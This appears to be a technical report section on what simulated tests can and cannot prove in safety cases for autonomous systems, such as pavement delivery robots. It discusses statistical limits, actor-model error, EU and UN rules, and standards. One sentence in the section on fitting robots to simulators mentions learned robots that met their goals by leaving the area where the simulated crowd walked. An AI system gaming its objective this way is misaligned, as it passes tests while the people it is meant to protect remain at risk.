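A developer who wants to run delivery robots on public pavements needs a safety case, which may include simulated tests as evidence. How much those tests prove depends on what the developer claims. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What simulation can supply | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| This failure is possible | One run that ends in the failure | Reason to believe that the actors and the system could really behave that way |
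| This version is better than that one | Runs of both versions among the same actors | Reason to believe that the actor model doesn't favour either version |
| The failure rate is below a stated number | Many runs drawn from the behaviour distribution | Measurements of real behaviour, and a limit on the model's error |
| The system is safe for this use | Part of the evidence | A definition of acceptable risk, physical tests, evidence on other hazards, and monitoring after release |

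Some simulated failures are convincing without any data on how people behave. The contradictory messages between three aircraft with ACAS X resulted from how the systems coordinate, so engineers could confirm the fault by examining the design. A collision with a child who reverses direction in a hundredth of a second is much less convincing, because no child can do that.

A claim that a system is safe for a stated use also has to address dangers unrelated to simulated pedestrians. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving driverless cars, buses and lorries. A manufacturer's safety analysis must cover loss of the connection to a remote operator, poor maintenance, tampering and cyberattacks, among other things. To meet the regulation's standard of acceptable risk, the manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is no more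 dangerous than a manually driven one, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety.

### How far a wrong model can shift the failure rate

A developer who claims that a failure rate is below some number has to allow for errors in the actor model. Let p(x) again be the modelled probability that the actors behave in way x during a run, and let r(x) be the real probability. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

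D = ½ Σ |r(x) − p(x)|.

Suppose a child running past the delivery robot can do one of three things:

| What the child does | Modelled probability | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | 95% | 90% |
| Turns back | 5% | 8% |
| Trips and falls | 0% | 2% |

The differences are 5, 3 and 2 percentage points, so D is 5 points. A robot that hits every child who turns back or falls will fail in 5% of simulated runs and 10% of real ones. No robot could show a larger gap with these probabilities, because the behaviours that are more common in reality have a combined probability only 5 points higher there than in simulation. A robot that hits only children who fall shows a smaller gap, with failure rates of 0% in simulation and 2% in reality.

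The real failure rate can therefore exceed the simulated one by at most D, provided the robot responds to each behaviour as it did in the simulator. If the simulated brakes are too good or the simulated camera images too clear, the developer must also add to D the share of real runs in which the robot fails but would have passed in the simulator because of that error.

Suppose the robot completes three billion simulated runs without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its simulated failure rate is below about one in a billion, with 95% confidence. Suppose also that one real run in 100,000 includes something the model cannot produce, such as a child who falls, and that the robot fails whenever this happens. Its real failure rate is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the upper limit estimated from simulation.

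This is the worst case. If the robot copes with 99 out of 100 unmodelled events, its real failure rate is about one in ten million. But the developer would need evidence for that 99%, which runs of the same model can't provide.

Wrong probabilities usually weaken a safety case less than behaviour missing from the model. If no dangerous behaviour is more than ten times as common in reality as in the model, a limit of one in a billion rises to one in 100 million.

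The longer a run lasts, the more time people have to do something the simulation doesn't model. A robot that spends ten minutes among 20 people is exposed to 12,000 person-seconds of behaviour. If each person does something unmodelled on average once in ten million seconds, or nearly four months of continuous activity, about one such run in 830 will include unmodelled behaviour.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one real run in 100,000 contains something the model couldn't produce, observers would have to watch about 300,000 real runs and find no such case. A limit of one in a billion would require about three billion runs. Simulation therefore replaces much of the work of testing the robot with the work of observing people. This can still be worthwhile, because fixed cameras can record people day and night before the robot exists and several developers can use the same recordings,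 although these recordings don't show how people react to the robot.

### Failure rates too low to measure

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the limits of testing safety-critical software, such as an airliner's flight controls, where the target may be less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

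Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing could not establish such rates. They also rejected two alternatives. The first, predicting future reliability from the history of faults found and fixed, still required far too much testing. The second was to run several separately written programs together, so that one could fail without causing an accident. Calculating their combined failure rate means assuming that the programs fail independently, which experiments can't confirm at such low rates.

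In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this person should put the probability of another s failure-free hours at about t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has about an even chance of lasting another year, and about a 1 in 11 chance of lasting ten more. To be 99% confident about the next year, the person would need to have seen 99 years without a failure. Anyone who claims more confidence than this must be relying on other knowledge, for example that the design is very simple.

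Fast simulators can shorten testing. If 1,000 computers each simulate events 1,000 times faster than real time, they complete three billion simulated hours in 125 days. But Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, so errors in the actor model still limit what the developer can claim.

### When a search finds nothing

An adversarial search that finds no failure may have missed one. Two of the five evolutionary searches for conflicts between small drones found nothing, although the other three found incidents with the same avoidance software.

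A search that finds no fault is some evidence that none exists, if engineers know how likely the search was to find one. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the delivery robot has a certain kind of fault, and that a search would find such a fault 60% of the time. After one search finds nothing, the probability that the fault exists falls to 29% (0.2/0.7). After three independent searches find nothing, it falls to 6%. Engineers can estimate the search's success rate by planting faults, as Huck and colleagues did in their robot cells. The estimate may be too high, because people tend to plant faults they already know how to look for.

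Lesage and Alexander (2021) present *SASSI*, a method for testing robot arms that work beside people. They also warn that a lack of observed hazards does not guarantee safety, so they record which combinations of conditions the tests have reached. For example, if the two conditions are that the arm is moving too fast and that it is close to a person, the tests should produce both together, each one alone, and neither. If one combination never occurs, the testers know that they have not examined it. Tests that reach every combination can still leave some situations untested. The simulated operator stood still throughout each run, so the tests provided no evidence about someone who walks into the arm.

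When a simulator can't reproduce a hazard exactly, it is useful for a safety case to test for a broader condition that includes the hazard. In one study, any contact between the arm and the operator counted as a collision, however gentle. A broader condition causes false alarms, which engineers can examine and dismiss, but it is less likely than a narrower one to hide a real danger.

### Fitting the robot to the simulator

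Repairing the faults found in a simulator improves the test results more than it improves the robot. Suppose the delivery robot has 50 faults, each of which makes it fail in one run in a million. A search finds 30 of them, and the engineers repair those. The robot then passes every test when they repeat them, but the 20 remaining faults still make it fail in 20 runs per million.

A repair may also work only in the simulator. For example, every simulated child might slow down for half a second before turning back. If the engineers make the robot brake whenever a child slows down, it will pass the tests but still hit a real child who turns back without slowing down. Robots that learn in a simulator can learn such tricks without anyone noticing, like the robots that reached their goals by leaving the square where the simulated crowd was walking.

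Machine-learning researchers guard against this by keeping some data out of training, and robot testers can do the same. Tests with new random seeds show whether a repair works beyond the recorded failures. A second actor model that the engineers have not used during development is a harder test because its simulated people behave differently. Once the engineers start repairing failures found with the second model, it becomes part of development and they need another.

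Having different people build the second model also helps, but they may have the same blind spots. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 versions of a program, which students had written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Alexander and colleagues cite the experiment to support their warning about assumptions that testers share with programmers.

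Suppose the designers of a robot overlook 10% of the dangerous things people do. If the testers independently overlook 10%, both groups will overlook only 1%. But if the testers work in the same city as the designers and read the same accident reports, they might overlook 60% of what the designers missed, which is 6% of the total.

Alexander and colleagues see situation coverage as a partial remedy. The testers list conditions and a program combines them into tests, so the testers are less likely to repeat the designers' assumptions than if they chose each test themselves. However, the program can't include anything the testers left off the list.

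### Evidence that depends less on the actor model

Comparing two versions of a robot is often easier than measuring how safe either one is, because a mistake in the actor model may affect both in the same way. The comparison can still be wrong if the versions respond differently to behaviour the model leaves out. Suppose the old version fails in 40 simulated runs per million and the new version in 10. In another 50 real runs per million, people do something the model leaves out, and the old version always handles it while the new one always fails. The real failure rates are then about 40 and 60 per million, so the new version is worse. If the unmodelled behaviour occurs in only 20 runs per million, the new version is still better, with about 30 failures per million against 40.

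Model error is therefore less likely to reverse a large simulated advantage than a small one. A reversal is also less likely if the new version has only a minor change, because the two versions will respond to most unmodelled behaviour in the same way.

Developers can also calculate how wrong the model would have to be before a claim failed. This is a form of *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much results change when the assumptions do. Suppose the robot hits one in 1,000 of the children who turn back in front of it, and the developer claims that this causes fewer than one collision per million trips. The claim holds as long as a child turns back on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The developer only needs to show that the rate is below this limit, and observing 3,000 trips on which no child turned back would be enough to support that.

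A thorough analysis also includes different kinds of actor model. In the tests with four simulated crowds, the best controller collided in 1% to 13% of runs, depending on how the people moved. Reporting only one of these figures would hide most of the uncertainty, and even the full range covers only the kinds of crowd that someone thought to simulate.

Other evidence may not depend on how people behave. A 30-kilogram delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second has about 34 joules of kinetic energy, but at 0.5 metres per second it has less than 4, whatever a nearby child does. Limiting the robot's speed near children therefore reduces the harm it can do, even in situations the testers didn't foresee.

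An independent safety device can also strengthen the case. If the robot's main software misses a child in one encounter in 10,000, and a separate emergency brake fails to respond in one in 100, both will fail in one encounter in a million, provided the failures are independent. The failures won't be independent if both systems use cameras and low sun blinds them. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because showing that the failures are independent would take a great many tests.

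Monitoring after release can reveal errors in the simulation before anyone is hurt. Suppose the simulation predicts 10 emergency stops for children per 100,000 trips, and the robots record 30. If the prediction were right, the chance of so many stops would be less than one in a million, so the developer can be confident that something in the simulation is wrong. The EU regulation requires a similar check for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must report every year and show that performance on the road is consistent with what they found before launch. They must report serious collisions without delay.

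The drawback is that the public faces any danger the developer missed. Starting with a few robots, at low speed and in quiet streets, limits the harm, but the developer then learns little about busy streets.

### What the EU rules require of simulation

The EU regulation is in force, and the version that applies dates from 24 March 2026. It covers driverless vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, as well as cars that park themselves. Pavement delivery robots fall outside it. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, especially for situations that are hard to create on a track, if they show that their tools are credible. Among other things, they must:

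- measure the variation in models with random elements, and make sure they can repeat a run exactly
- identify the parameters that affect the results most
- estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models, and add suitable safety margins
- show that the simulated results agree well enough with real ones for the purpose of the test

Many set-ups of the CARLA simulator would probably fail the requirement for exact repetition. The requirement to estimate structural uncertainty could improve tests with simulated people. The regulation gives comparing different modelling approaches as one example of how to do this, so a manufacturer could run the same car among two kinds of simulated pedestrian.

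The regulation does not explicitly require manufacturers to validate how simulated people behave. The phrase "road user interaction" appears once in this context, as an example of what a model of the surroundings may contain. Manufacturers can choose to validate that model, the sensors, the vehicle or a combination of them. A manufacturer might therefore compare simulated braking with track tests but never compare simulated pedestrians with real ones. An official could still object, because the manufacturer has to justify its assumptions and account for uncertainty in the whole set of tools.

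The regulation also contains a version of the uniformity hypothesis, since manufacturers must validate the simulator in enough scenarios to ensure that it performs the same way in others. This aim is sensible but very hard to achieve for human behaviour, because a pedestrian model that fits ordinary crossings may not correctly predict how a drunk person crosses.

Simulation can't replace the physical tests. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of them, in which dummies or other targets can stand in for people. In the standard crossing test, the pedestrian target moves at walking pace, 5 kilometres per hour. The set also includes a pedestrian who swerves in the vehicle's lane, and officials can add further scenarios. But a manufacturer could pass the listed tests without its car being tested with a child who runs out and turns back.

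The amendment *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for cars that park themselves but left the principles for judging simulation unchanged. It was a step towards selling such cars in unlimited numbers. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU.

### New UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted international rules for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles under different systems. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned about one version, UN Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months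 of the notification. NHTSA (2026) has asked for public comments on a draft of the other version, partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules.

Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules relied on audited safety management instead of stated performance figures. UN meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) likewise describe rules that depend more on the safety case and on monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests.

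According to the same reports, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. Experts also noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Such a list helps testers decide which actors to simulate, but it does not rule out unrealistic behaviour, such as a dog running into the road faster than a real dog could.

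Much of what simulated tests can support in a safety case depends on how officials interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance, with a revised version due in September 2026. One proposal would let officials use virtual tests to check claims in a safety case, within the limits of what the simulator can do. Participants in a separate UN workshop discussed letting virtual tests replace physical ones in vehicle regulations more generally. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the issues the workshop left unresolved, so participants had not yet agreed how accurate a simulator must be.

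### Standards and guidance for safety cases

Voluntary standards give developers more freedom. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case with supporting evidence and an independent assessment. It also calls for developers to choose measurements that will show, after release, whether the safety case's claims still hold. It sets no pass mark for safety, so a developer who relies on simulated pedestrians has to argue that they are realistic enough.

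Hodge and colleagues describe two standards for road vehicles that bear more directly on rare situations. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog. Developers must test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones, and can use randomised simulation for the search. PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in vehicles, requires artificial edge cases to expose gaps in the data and the software, but doesn't specify how developers should create or check them.

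The University of York's guidance for autonomous systems in complex environments, known as SACE, applies to more than road vehicles and divides the work into eight stages. Hodge and colleagues, also at York, say that simulated scenarios can help in three of them: identifying dangerous interactions with the surroundings, testing the system at the limits of its intended conditions, and verifying its behaviour. SACE encourages developers to cover a wide range of scenarios in simulation, but they find that it offers little guidance on how. Lesage and Alexander hold that a safety case must show that the simulated surroundings represent the real ones, which for a delivery robot include children.
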